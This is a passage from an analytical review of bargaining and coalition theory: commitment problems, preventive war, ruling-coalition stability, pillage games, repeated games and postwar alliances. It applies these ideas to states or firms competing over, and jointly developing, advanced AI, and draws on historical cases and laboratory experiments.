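These models leave out the possibility that the rising side could reassure its rival by agreeing to limit its own future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to a two-period model by letting each offer divide both the prize and the resources that will determine the odds in the next period. Every equilibrium is then peaceful, no matter how large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

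The example with *V* = 100 shows why the rising side would agree. Suppose B is on course for an 80% chance of winning. It can prevent an attack by giving A today's prize and limiting its own growth so that A's later chance stays at about 49.4%. B gives up nearly all its additional power but still gets about 55.6 in the future, compared with 45.45 from a war today.

States have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive response. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia looked for ways to compensate Austria and did so through the partition of Poland. Chadefaux also cites treaties that limited warships or pooled coal and steel production. He suspects that such restraint is much more common than the record suggests, because states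 that expect a buildup to cause trouble may never begin one. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both a treaty and the absence of one count as evidence for it.

Chadefaux is clear about where the remedy could fail:

- A state can't give away knowledge, experience or morale as it can give away ships.
- Some capabilities come in steps too large to adjust precisely, such as a first nuclear weapon.
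- The sources of power may also be sources of wealth. China might not be willing to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours.

Chadefaux answers the first difficulty by arguing that knowledge is of little use without material means. If the two matter equally and a state's know-how grows tenfold, the state can keep its power constant by giving up nine-tenths of its material capabilities. For AI, that would mean giving up most of the computing power that runs the systems. But that computing power would also produce the new wealth, so this answer raises the third difficulty. When power and wealth overlap in this way, Chadefaux finds that war can return if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining one, because it will then refuse to make large sacrifices now.

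### Visible and hidden programmes

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid power shifts result from a decision to invest in military power, and rarely from uneven economic growth. Powell also suspected that economic growth usually shifts military power too slowly to set off war in his model. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, cites Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Their economies were catching up with the American one, but neither built a large military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as a threat to its security.

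An investment takes time to pay off, so a rival that sees it can attack before then. In the two-period example with *V* = 10, suppose A and B would normally split everything equally. B can start a programme that would cut A's later chance of winning from 50% to 20%.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B starts no programme | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| A discovers the programme in time and attacks | 4.95 | 4.95 |
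| The programme succeeds unseen | 2.3 | 8.7 |

If A is sure to see the programme, B won't start one, because 4.95 is less than 5.5. The threat of preventive war then keeps the peace, and the commitment problem never arises. If the programme can be hidden, B gains by trying unless A has at least an 85% chance of discovering it in time. A knows this, and does better to attack than to wait once it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that B has a secret programme. If A attacks at that threshold, B will have no programme five times out of six.

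Debs and Monteiro conclude that war requires uncertainty about whether a shift is coming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. In a discussion under his article, Kocher mentions an objection from the political scientist David Lake that the administration was not uncertain, because everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. Lake's objection weakens the case as an example of doubt, but a false belief held with confidence is even more likely to lead to an attack. The invasion still fits the general claim that hidden programmes, or the impossibility of proving that there are none, make preventive war likely.

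### Slow shifts and uncertain ones

However, Krainin (2015) found that even a relatively slow power shift can cause a preventive war if it persists, and that the war may come only after a delay. The two-period formula can show how, if "today" stands for a whole decade. Suppose that each year counts for 1% less than the one before and that A's chance of winning will fall by 2 percentage points a year for ten years. No single year's fall is large enough to meet Powell's condition for unavoidable conflict. But the first ten years together are worth only about a tenth as much as everything after them, so *V* is about 9.5, and a fall of 18 points is enough to make conflict unavoidable. The total fall is 20 points, so even if B gave A everything for ten years, it couldn't compensate A for what followed.

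Nobody knows a decade in advance how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* assumes that states estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities, whereas standard models assume that states foresee them. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard ones. The same uncertainty makes the theory hard to test against history. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, an empirical study, points out that a proper test has to measure what leaders expected, which may differ from how power actually changed.

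Uncertainty prevents war mainly when a state can watch what happens and still act in time. If the outcome arrives all at once, A must decide based on its average chance of winning. At *V* = 100, with B keeping the later saving, a 2% chance that B's programme will leave A helpless is enough to make A attack. At *V* = 10, the chance must be about 12%. If the prize is large enough, a small chance of a large shift in power can therefore provoke A as much as a modest shift that is certain.

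Rivals may also be unsure of each other's goals. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its interests conflict with the rising state's. If the declining state responds with limited containment, well short of war, a hostile rising state has less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes more believable, and can be enough to avert a preventive war even when the power shift is large. In this model, such a war is rational only if the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. This result is more encouraging for rivals who could live with each other's success than for states that already know they want the same thing, such as control of the technology.

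### A secret, fast and uncertain technology

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's two causes of war, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of an attack before one state builds superintelligence. The argument's strength depends on how the technology develops.

Debs and Monteiro's account fits best while rivals are trying to build such a system, although only part of a large AI project can be hidden. Data centres and their power supplies are hard to conceal, but a better algorithm, or a model that a company uses only internally, may leave no visible sign. A rival can therefore more reliably threaten to respond to a project's size than to its results. Kocher thought the United States could deter China from building a navy with global reach because the ships would be easy to see and would take decades to pay off. A leap in AI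 capabilities might be hard to see and pay off quickly.

If an intelligence explosion began, Powell's condition would be more relevant, because power could shift a long way within months and the rival would have little time to act. If AI instead raised one economy's growth rate for many years, Krainin's result would apply. Rivals would then have time to negotiate, but they would need an agreement that lasted as long as the faster growth. Chadefaux's remedy is available in both cases, but only for the parts of the technology that the parties can count and limit, so it would work better for chips than for ideas.

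Rivals would probably be slower to attack at first if the results were uncertain, since governments rarely start wars over projects that may come to nothing. There is some reason to doubt this, because even a small chance of a huge prize can justify an attack. But that calculation assumes that leaders take seriously a prize a hundred times larger than today's and expect no share of the savings from a later peace. It also leaves out the possibility that both sides would lose control of the technology, which would make winning worth less to either.

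An open war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than either side hoped to gain, and a state whose rival can still retaliate may not be declining in the sense that matters here. But in these models, using power can also mean acts short of open war, such as sabotaging a data centre, stealing a model's weights or starting a crash programme. If such a move did little damage and could decide who won, it would resemble the case in which conflict destroys 1% of the total. In that case, a fall of 1.5 points is enough to make conflict worthwhile, even if the declining side could count on keeping everything that peace would save. Covert action may therefore be a more likely result of this commitment problem than invasion, and a partner inside a joint project would be better placed to attempt it than any outsider.

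## Which winning coalitions hold together

A partner in a joint project needs help to take over unless it is stronger than all the others together. Its helpers must consider what will happen to them afterwards. If A and B push out C, the stronger of the two may then push out the other. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) builds a theory of ruling coalitions around this problem, for societies whose institutions cannot make political promises binding. A victorious coalition also lacks institutions that can bind its members to their promises.

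### How a coalition shrinks

Every party in the model has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much. A subgroup can take over if it has more than a share α of the coalition's total power, where α is at least 0.5 and less than 1. When α is 0.5, a subgroup wins if it is stronger than all the other members combined, which amounts to majority rule with votes weighted by power. A higher α means that attackers need a bigger margin. The coalition then shrinks in steps:

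1. A member proposes a subgroup to rule in place of the present coalition.
2. If members with more than a share α of the present power vote for it, the subgroup takes over. Everyone else loses their power and their share of the prize for good.
3. The survivors repeat the process, measuring α against their own smaller total.
4. When no further expulsion can win enough votes, whoever remains is the ruling coalition. In the simplest version, its members divide the prize in proportion to their power.

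Survivors gain from every expulsion because fewer parties share the same prize. A party with power 3 gets a quarter of the prize in a coalition with total power 12, but three-sevenths in one with total power 7, so it will vote for the smaller coalition if it expects to remain in it.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group inside it is strong enough to take over. Because the definition refers to itself, it is applied to the smallest groups first. A single party is self-enforcing because it has nobody to expel. Pairs can then be checked against single parties, trios against single parties and pairs, and so on. If several self-enforcing groups could take over, the one with the least total power does so, because each of its members does better there than in any of the others.

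The central insight is that a coalition is safe when every subgroup able to seize control would itself fall apart.

### Two, three and four partners

Two unequal partners can never hold together under majority rule. If their powers are 3 and 4, the stronger one expels the weaker immediately.

A coalition of A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, is stable. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. Joining B against C would raise A's share of the prize from a quarter to three-sevenths, but B would then expel A. B has the same reason to refuse C's help against A. Since the weaker member of any pair would refuse to join, all three stay. Under majority rule, any trio is stable if each member is weaker than the other two combined and no two have exactly the same power. Two equal members could expel the third and remain as a stable pair.

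Now suppose a fourth partner, D, has a power of 10. The four have a combined power of 22, so a takeover needs more than 11. D can't win alone, and no group of three that includes D is stable, because D would be stronger than its two partners combined. A, B and C are already a stable trio and have 12 between them, so they remove D, even though it is the strongest party.

With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest party is eliminated instead. The three weaker parties could outvote the strongest, but the party with 7 would then outweigh the other two combined. The only stable trio is 4, 7 and 10, in which the strongest member has slightly less power than the other two combined.

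D's fate depends on its power in an odd way. The table fixes the power of A, B and C at 3, 4 and 5 and omits cases where D's power equals one of these values.

| D's power | Who rules under majority rule |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, B and C |
| Between 1 and 5 | A, B and D |
| Between 5 and 12 | A, B and C |
| Above 12 | D alone |

In the second row, D replaces C because A and B get larger shares alongside a weaker third partner. In the third row, extra power doesn't help D until it has enough to beat everyone. With a power of 10, D would benefit from giving up more than half of it, if it could do so irrevocably. C would then be in danger instead, and would have the same reason to cut its power below D's.

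None of the rows has all four ruling together. Under majority rule, a stable trio can't take in a newcomer, because either the trio or the newcomer is strong enough to rule without the other. If the parties have nearly but not exactly equal power, the coalitions that hold have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members. A coalition of four fails because three of its members would be stable without the fourth. A coalition of seven holds because any smaller majority within it has four, five or six members and would shrink to three.

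### The partner whose power is growing

In the running example, the technology is on C's territory. A has a power of 3 and B has 4, and the coalition stays stable as C's power grows from 5 to 7. Once the technology raises C's power above 7, C can expel both of the others and keep everything.

Growth is dangerous here only if it is uneven. If the technology tripled everyone's power, to 9, 12 and 15, the same three would still rule. If it raised C's power to 8 and each of the others gained one unit, C would still be weaker than A and B together.

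The model holds power fixed, so it can't show how C's partners would respond if they saw C's rise coming, but its logic suggests that they may turn on C before the machines work. Today A refuses to help B against C because B would expel A afterwards. If A expects C to expel it anyway, it loses nothing by helping, and B stands to gain. Their attack would be preventive, like a declining state's attack on a rising rival, but within an alliance. C could remove the motive by verifiably keeping its power below 7.

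### When partners are harder to expel

Suppose defence becomes easier, so a takeover requires more than 60% of the coalition's power, or more than 7.2 out of 12. A and B, with 7, can no longer expel C. B and C, with 9, can still expel A, and their pair is now stable, because C would need more than 5.4 to expel B but has only 5. B and C therefore expel A, which raises B's share of the prize from 33% to 44% and C's from 42% to 56%.

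A was safe under majority rule only because B was afraid of C. A rule that protects B from C also takes away B's reason to protect A. Raising the threshold further doesn't steadily improve matters:

| Share of power needed for a takeover | Who rules |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | A, B and C |
| More than 56% | B and C |
| More than 57.5% | A and B |
| More than 60% | B and C |
| More than 65% | A and C |
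| More than 70% | B and C |
| More than 75% | A, B and C |

Each partner loses its place in the coalition at some threshold. The rule protects everyone by itself only at 75%, because even the strongest pair falls short of that threshold. A modest protection against domination, such as a few hardened sites or a weighted vote slightly above a simple majority, could therefore push out the weakest partner.

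C's growth changes this result too. At the 60% threshold, B is safe in a coalition with just C only while C's power is at most 6. If A is still a member, C can't take over until its power passes 10.5. A farsighted B that expects C's power to pass 6 should therefore keep A in the coalition, even though B would gain by expelling A now.

### Minimal coalitions and binding promises

The political scientist William Riker instead predicted in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winning coalitions would be only just large enough to win, since every extra member takes a share of the spoils. Among A, B and C, that coalition would be A and B, with a combined power of 7 out of 12.

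If four parties have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the smallest winning coalition is the 2 and the 10, which is the one Riker's principle predicts. Acemoglu and his co-authors' theory predicts a much larger coalition of the 4, the 7 and the 10, which leaves out the 2. The predictions differ because they depend on whether the 10 can commit to keeping its partner. If it can, a weak partner is attractive because it needs only a small share. If it can't, the weak partner has no reason to accept the offer.

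Riker's principle fits coalitions whose members can rely on the agreed split, such as parties in a well-run legislature. *Too Big to Prevail* experimentally examined coalitions whose players can reopen the split after the coalition forms. It predicted that a player could suffer from being too strong, because others would expect it to demand more later, and the experiment confirmed this. The partner most likely to come out ahead in a joint technology project may therefore have the hardest time recruiting members, unless it can bind itself not to demand a larger share later.

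The economist Gordon Tullock conjectured that military juntas tend to end in one-man rule, as the members purge one another. In a version of the model without a fixed end, this happens if the members are short-sighted. A and B expel C for the immediate gain, and B then expels A. Patient members foresee the second purge and refuse to start the first. Ruling coalitions then end up larger than in democracies, where institutions protect the members of a minimal coalition from each other. Laboratory subjects who played a simplified version behaved more as the farsighted theory predicts once they had some practice, which a real junta may not get.

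### When wealth is power

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, nobody can take over a rival's power or give away their own. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) has no such restriction. In it, any coalition can rob a weaker one at no cost and with certain success, and the stolen wealth can also add to the taker's power. In the version called "wealth is power", a group's power equals its members' total wealth. One division of the wealth beats another if those who would gain from the change have more total wealth beforehand than those who would lose. Anyone who would neither gain nor lose stays out of the fight.

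Jordan looked for a stable set, a collection of divisions in which none beats another and every division outside the collection loses to at least one inside it. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the stable set for three parties who share one unit of wealth. It consists of the divisions in which one party has everything, two have half each, or one has half and the others have a quarter each.

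The last of these, a half and two quarters, rests on the same reasoning as the trio of 3, 4 and 5. The party with half could rob one of the others if the third did not intervene. It would then hold three-quarters and could rob the third as well. A third party that foresees this has reason to help the first victim, and their two quarters together equal the half.

Equal thirds are not stable, however. Any two parties can take the third's share and end up with half each, and neither can then take the other's. A and B don't have this option as long as B can't transfer any of its power. If B could transfer half a unit to A, each would have 3.5, their pair would be stable under majority rule, and they could expel C. Parties can transfer computing hardware, but mostly not experience or territory. The more of the partners' power is transferable, the more easily two of them can form a stable pair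 at the third's expense.

Stability depends on an exact balance of power, which a small error would upset. Jordan notes in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) that this balance is usually too delicate to support every efficient division. The results also change with the definition of power. Rowat and Kerber report that if numbers count for enough compared with wealth, nobody can hold everything alone, and only the half-and-half divisions are stable. Under another formula that combines numbers and wealth, no stable set exists. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (2023), Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara let parties differ in the power they have apart from wealth. If power rises linearly with wealth, they find a tension between having a stable set at all and having one in which every party owns something. That is discouraging for weak partners, since real states and firms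 usually differ in this way.

### Partners who meet again

Expulsion is permanent in the ruling-coalition model. Partners who can't permanently remove one another can deter cheating by threatening to punish it later. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study when such threats deter groups as well as individuals.

In their opening example, Ann, Bella and Carol are deciding who will share a room for two. Ann prefers Bella, Bella prefers Carol, and Carol prefers Ann. Sharing with a favourite is worth 3 a month, sharing with the other person 2, and being alone 1. No arrangement survives a single round. For example, if Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together.

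Suppose they choose again every month, and everyone expects that if Bella leaves with Carol, Carol will move in with Ann the next month and stay there. Bella would get 3 in the first month and 1 every month after that, instead of 2 every month. She stays if next month matters at least half as much to her as this one. The threat is believable because Carol and Ann would both want to carry it out.

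The same device could protect three equal partners who share one unit a year when any two can vote themselves the whole of it. If two of them do, the third joins with the one who took the larger share and shuts out the other from the next year on. The excluded partner would have received at most half a unit once and then nothing, instead of a third of a unit every year. Anyone who later abandons the new arrangement to side with the excluded partner is excluded next. The plan works if the partners value a unit next year at least half as much as a unit this year.

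Ali and Liu argue that, as a general principle, a coalition can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. If those interests differ at all, patient players can split the coalition by punishing one member and rewarding another. Punishments that hurt everybody equally usually fail, because everyone who has to carry them out would rather call them off.

Members of a breakaway group can align their interests by paying each other, but only if the payments are secret. When everyone can see who paid whom, the other players can still single out one member to punish. With secret payments, a pair can compensate whichever of them suffers, and in the example of the three equal partners no division survives. Ali and Liu find a similar effect in bargaining where some players have a veto. In a single round, the veto players take the whole surplus. Repeated bargaining can sustain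 a more equal division, but not if the players can pay each other secretly. A partner with the machines on its territory may have something like a veto, so the other partners have a strong interest in seeing all side deals.

As with Fearon's gunslingers, the argument doesn't help a partner who has no future. It therefore applies to allies before victory, or to winners who each keep something the others can't take.

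### Agreements inside agreements

Some partners can bind themselves, at least partly, through treaties or contracts. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies what happens when such agreements nest, as when two countries link their carbon markets and their bloc then signs a wider agreement with others. Everyone a new agreement covers has to approve it, and all its signatories share the gain. When an inner agreement ends, every agreement built on it ends too, because one of their signatories no longer exists.

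Heitzig compares two exit rules. Under the first, terminating an agreement requires the consent of everyone in the outermost agreement that the termination would destroy. Under the second, any member can end an agreement alone, as most treaties allow. Under both rules, the parties never dissolve an agreement that includes everybody, however patient or impatient they are.

When exit requires everyone's consent, the all-inclusive agreement holds because all members would have to expect to gain by leaving. They can't all do better elsewhere, since the all-inclusive agreement produces the largest total. When one member can leave alone, a party that wanted to break up an inner agreement would have done so just before the final signing rather than sign, so the all-inclusive agreement would not have formed.

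It is less certain that the parties ever reach such an agreement. Heitzig proves that they do if there are only three of them, if they care little enough about the future, or if exit requires consent and every party prefers any all-inclusive arrangement to any smaller one. Otherwise they might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. They can't do this on a fixed schedule, but it is unknown whether they could do it at random. The question remains open for very patient parties who can leave freely, which Heitzig thinks is the most realistic case for sovereign states.

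Parties that sign early weaken their own position. In one example with three identical parties, the best possible total is 13.5. If all sign together, each gets 4.5. If A and B sign first and C joins later, C gets 5.5 and the others get 4 each. Everyone would therefore like to join last. Patient parties lose less by holding out, so patience doesn't necessarily help.

These results look much more hopeful than the ruling-coalition theory, but they leave out the main danger. Heitzig excludes cases in which one party goes and the rest carry on together, and expulsion is such a case. The model also assumes that parties never cheat on an agreement while they are still in it, and it allows transfers of any size between them. For software agents that negotiate on behalf of others, Heitzig recommends making exit depend on the other parties' consent, for instance through deposits that a party forfeits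 if it leaves. Heitzig warns that an agreement nobody can leave may become a trap in the real world, where parties make mistakes and circumstances change, and that an agreement among all the negotiating parties can be a cartel against everyone else.

### Costs, exile and uncertain strength

Acemoglu and his co-authors assume in their basic argument that expelling a partner destroys none of the prize. If every expulsion destroyed the same share of the prize, the trio of A, B and C, with power 3, 4 and 5, would still hold under majority rule. Once A and B had expelled C, B would expel A unless that destroyed at least 43% of the prize. But A gains nothing from expelling C if an expulsion destroys 42% or more, so A has no reason to expel C whatever the share destroyed.

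The trio can break up if expelling one member would destroy more of the prize than expelling another. Suppose that A could wreck half the prize if B turned on it, while expelling C would destroy only a tenth. B would then keep A on, and the two could safely expel C. A's share would rise from 25% to 39% of the original prize. A's ability to retaliate protects A, but it also removes A's fear of being expelled next, which had protected C. The 60% threshold similarly protected B but left A exposed.

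C is also safer because expulsion is permanent. If C could survive in exile with its power intact, A would have less to fear from joining B to expel C, because A could call C back if B turned on it. A and C would then have a combined power of 8 against B's 4. A winning coalition may therefore hold together partly because expelled members can't return to help those who remain.

A more serious weakness is the theory's assumption that the stronger side always wins. In the opening section's example, each side's chance of winning was proportional to its power. If that held here, A would have a 7/12 chance of beating C with B's help and then a 3/7 chance of beating B. Its overall chance of taking everything would be a quarter, which is the share it already has, and the fighting would also destroy something. Even C with a power of 8 would gain nothing by attacking, because its chance of winning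 would be 8/15, the same as its share as a peaceful partner. The theory's sharp thresholds matter only when a small advantage in power brings almost certain victory, as it might with a successful transformative technology.

Uncertainty about who is stronger can make expulsion more tempting. Suppose A wrongly thinks it has a 70% chance of beating C with B's help and then a 50% chance of beating B. It expects to take everything 35% of the time. If each fight destroys a tenth of the prize, that chance is worth about 28% of the original prize, which is more than A's quarter share. B may be equally optimistic, and the two could then agree to an expulsion that at least one of them will regret.

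The partners may also stay together because they still need one another against outsiders. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on regimes that face protests and revolutions from outside as well as coups from within. If outsiders still have a combined power of 10, the trio can dominate them with its power of 12, but no pair can, so expelling anyone would end the coalition's dominance. C would need its partners until its own power passed 10. If the outsiders had disarmed, C could do without its partners once its power passed 7.

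## What winning coalitions have done after victory

Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later went to war with each other.

That is 46%, but there are too few cases to estimate the underlying rate precisely. Even if the coalitions were independent trials, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 65%. Larger coalitions also have more pairs of members that could fight. Two members form one pair, while ten form 45. If every pair independently had a 2% chance of a later war, 2% of two-member coalitions would see one, compared with about 60% of ten-member coalitions, even though their members were equally loyal.

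### How long the peace lasted

William Riker, whose theory of minimal coalitions came up earlier, was more pessimistic. After looking at the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, he concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". Total victory removes the losers. The winners are then a coalition of everyone, with nobody left to win anything from, so he expected them to start quarrelling among themselves.

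Davis, in *Victims of Success?*, a research report for NATO, tested this idea on five great-power coalitions that won wars between 1814 and 1945. He judged that a coalition had fallen out if its members began to balance against one another, or couldn't divide the gains because each feared that another would gain more. Only the Second World War coalition fell out by this standard, and he thinks power only partly explains even that case. For each coalition, the table gives his verdict and the date of the first later war between major members.

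| War won | Davis's verdict | First later war between major members | Years after victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1815 | Alliance renewed | Britain and Russia, 1854 | 39 |
| Crimean War, 1856 | No falling-out | France and Austria, 1859 | 3 |
| Danish War, 1864 | Split over German unity, not the spoils | Prussia and Austria, 1866 | 2 |
| First World War, 1918 | No falling-out between Britain and France | Italy against Britain and France, 1940 | 22 |
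| Second World War, 1945 | Fell out, largely over principles | China against the US and Britain, 1950 | 5 |

In all five coalitions, some members eventually went to war with each other, but a war 39 years after victory is weak evidence about the bargain made at the time. Two states with a 1% chance of war each year for unrelated reasons would have about a 40% chance of fighting within 50 years.

The dates also depend on who counts as a member. Austria joined the Crimean alliance but never fought Russia. If Austria is excluded and Italy counts as Sardinia's successor, the first war in that row is Italy's against Turkey in 1911, 55 years after victory. China had a different government when it fought in Korea than it had as an ally in 1945.

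Davis argues persuasively that victors seldom fight over the spoils straight away, but the Danish case is less reassuring than he suggests. Prussia and Austria divided the duchies they had taken, with Schleswig going to Prussia and Holstein to Austria, but both regarded the division as a way to buy time. A year later they went to war over who would lead Germany. Partners who jointly won control of a transformative technology might also find it easy to divide the immediate gains and much harder to agree on who should lead.

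### Why a strong loser can help

Phillips and Wolford use a game-theoretic model to explain why some winning coalitions last and others break up. When power shifts among the winners, they face the usual commitment problem over the postwar settlement. A defeated side that is still powerful and wants to overturn the settlement can make the rising partner's promises more believable. The winners then have a reason to stay together even where they would otherwise have fought each other.

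Their statistical models of war between former partners show the same pattern. Shifts in power within a coalition are associated with a higher risk of war, but only when the defeated side is not too powerful.

The two-period example from the discussion of commitment problems shows how this could work. A and B would be equally likely to win if they fought each other today, the future is worth 100 times as much as the present, and a war between them destroys a tenth of the total. Suppose such a war, now or later, also gives their defeated enemy some chance of taking everything. The table shows how many percentage points A's chance of beating B would have to fall by the second period for A to prefer fighting today.

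| Enemy's chance of taking everything if A and B fight | B keeps what later peace saves | A and B split it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.7 | A never fights |

As with a more destructive war, the added losses restrain A much more if A and B share the benefit of peace. B has a reason to share it if it needs A's help to hold off the enemy, so the enemy's presence protects A mainly by giving it leverage over B.

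Tsar Alexander I made a similar calculation after Napoleon's defeat. According to Davis, he opposed breaking up France partly because a remaining French threat would discourage Austria and Prussia from acting independently in central Europe. The weaker members of a technology coalition could have the same motive for leaving outsiders some power. In the earlier example of a trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5, outsiders with a combined power of 10 kept the strongest partner dependent on the other two, so those two would be unwise to help disarm the outsiders.

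Coalition partners that face an outside threat may still leave most of the work to one member. In the model in *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026), raising a great power's payoff from war strengthens deterrence but also encourages its partners to free ride.

### Partners who want the same things

*The Politics of Military Coalitions* (Wolford, 2015) finds that coalitions whose members have similar foreign policy preferences tend to cooperate for longer after victory. States prefer such partners, but become less selective when a partner would add a lot of military strength. A party that badly needs another's computing power or territory may therefore choose a partner it will find hard to cooperate with after victory.

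The events of 1945 fit this account fairly well. As victory approached, Churchill sought to balance the Soviet Union by staying close to the United States. If power were all that mattered, Britain and the Soviet Union, the two weaker partners, should have combined against the United States. Davis thinks Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in Eastern Europe was decisive, and doubts that a democratic Soviet Union would have fallen out with its allies. Nobody can test that counterfactual, but Britain's choice is hard to explain without its preference for American values over Soviet ones.

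Similar values may offer less protection when the prize is control itself. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss suggest that democracies find it easier to join coalitions because victors may be able to share democratic war aims without diluting them. Security from a common danger is one such aim, because if one partner stops an aggressor or prevents an AI disaster, the others benefit just as much. But only one partner can have sole command of the world's most powerful AI system.

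### When no outside threat is left

A technology that removed every outside threat would remove the enemy that helps hold a coalition together. If it also changed the balance of power among the winners, they would be in the situation that Phillips and Wolford associate with war between former partners. This inference is reasonable but goes beyond the historical record, because no coalition since 1815 has overcome everyone outside it.

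The Second World War is the nearest case in the table. Germany's unconditional surrender removed it from the European balance of power, and the countries that defeated it soon became rivals. But they were already divided over how to govern Europe, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war. NATO, by contrast, has outlived the Soviet Union by decades, although the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz called it "a disappearing thing" as the Cold War was ending. NATO isn't a clean test either, because Russia kept its nuclear arsenal.

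The 26 coalitions are too few to settle the matter statistically. If they were divided evenly by whether power shifted and whether the loser stayed strong, each of the four groups would have only six or seven members, and reclassifying one coalition's outcome would change its group's failure rate by about 15 percentage points. Researchers can get more observations by following every pair of partners year by year, but these observations still come from the same 26 victories.

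States also choose their partners and, to some extent, how strong to leave the loser. If others shared Alexander's reasoning, the coalitions most likely to quarrel would have taken the most care to leave the loser strong, and the data would understate how much a strong enemy helps. Other biases could lead the data to overstate it. For example, victors who already trusted one another might be more willing to let a former enemy recover, and their trust would then look like an effect of the enemy's strength. States may also avoid partners they expect to fight later, in which case rivals forced together by circumstances would be more likely to fight each other than past partners were.

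### Laboratory alliances after victory

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports an experiment in which two allies faced a single opponent and, if they won, might have to fight each other for the prize. Former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Players anticipated this fight, so the alliance put less effort into beating its opponent.

An earlier version of the paper, based on sessions with 240 students in Munich in 2010, reached a somewhat different result. The prize in the main contest was 450 points. Players could spend up to 250 points, which they lost whether or not they won. Each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total spending. In some sessions, victorious allies split the prize equally. In others, they competed for all of it in a second contest with the same rules. A separate group of 24 students played only this second contest, with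 no alliance beforehand.

Subjects played 12 rounds, with partners and opponents randomly reassigned each round, and earned about €14 for an hour. The table compares the spending Ke and colleagues observed in the last six rounds with the spending theory predicts for people who care only about money.

| Points spent | Predicted | Observed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Both allies against the opponent, if they will share | 50 | 148 |
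| Both allies against the opponent, if they will fight | 18 | 134 |
| Each former ally against the other | 112.5 | 172 |
| Each stranger against another stranger | 112.5 | 180 |

In this version, neither the prospect of a later fight nor a shared victory made a statistically significant difference to spending. Among former allies, 37.5% said they had tried to keep their spending low so that both would do better, compared with 17% of strangers, but this had little effect on average spending. Former allies spent about 342 points between them fighting over a prize of 450. That left them an average of 54 points each from the second contest, when an even split would have given them 225 each.

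In both versions, winning together didn't make allies gentler with each other. The versions differ on whether the prospect of a later fight weakens an alliance beforehand, so that finding is less certain. The question matters for a joint technology project because partners who expect to fight over the technology might contribute less to building it, or might contribute just as much and then waste most of what they won.

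The allies who had to fight each other could not negotiate a division and could only fight less hard. The experiment therefore shows how much allies can lose when their alliance breaks down, but not how often partners who could bargain would let that happen.

### When the future matters more

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students bargain in a version of Fearon's model. In each round, player A proposed how to divide one unit with player B. If B rejected the proposal, each player lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them control of the unit for the rest of the game. B's chance of winning the lottery was 70% in the first round and 30% in every later round.

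The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round for half the students and a 70% chance for the other half. In the shorter game, an immediate fight was worth 0.8 units to B, so B should have accepted a first-round offer of about 0.73 along with the little it could expect later. In the longer game, an immediate fight was worth 2.13 units to B. Peace was worth only 1.56, even if A gave up the entire first unit, because A would offer much less in later rounds.

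Every student played each of the others in the session once, then played them all again. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer the second time through.

| First offer to B | Rejected in the shorter game | Rejected in the longer game |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 51% | 63% |
| At least half | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The overall difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08, one-sided), but the evidence is much stronger for offers of at least 0.7 (*p* < 0.01). Behaviour was still far from the theory, which predicts that B will reject everything in the longer game and that A will make an acceptable offer in the shorter one. In the shorter game, A offered only 0.63 on average, which explains some of the rejections.

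The first time students played, the overall rejection rates were almost the same, at 55% in the shorter game and 54% in the longer one. Students seem to have learned the danger of waiting as they played. Tingley also cites an independent 2009 experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, in which a different game also produced less efficient outcomes when players were more likely to meet again. Repeated dealings can help partners whose relative power is steady, but these results suggest that a long future makes things worse for a partner who is about to become weak.

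### Students and states

Researchers can't easily measure how far ahead political leaders look or what shifts in power those leaders expect, but researchers can set both conditions in a laboratory. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) also assigned the conditions for a commitment problem at random, which avoids the selection bias that arises because states choose their own partners and enemies.

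Experiments with students playing for small sums can show that incentives alone are enough to produce conflict. Historical cases can't isolate this effect because they always involve ideology and old grievances too. But the percentages don't apply to governments, whose leaders could lose their countries or their lives. Tingley sees no clear reason why other people would react to a longer future in the opposite way, though he notes that military officers might behave differently from students. His subjects behaved more as the theory predicts as they gained experience, so expert negotiators might be quicker to see a reason to strike. They would also have a better idea of what a real war could destroy.

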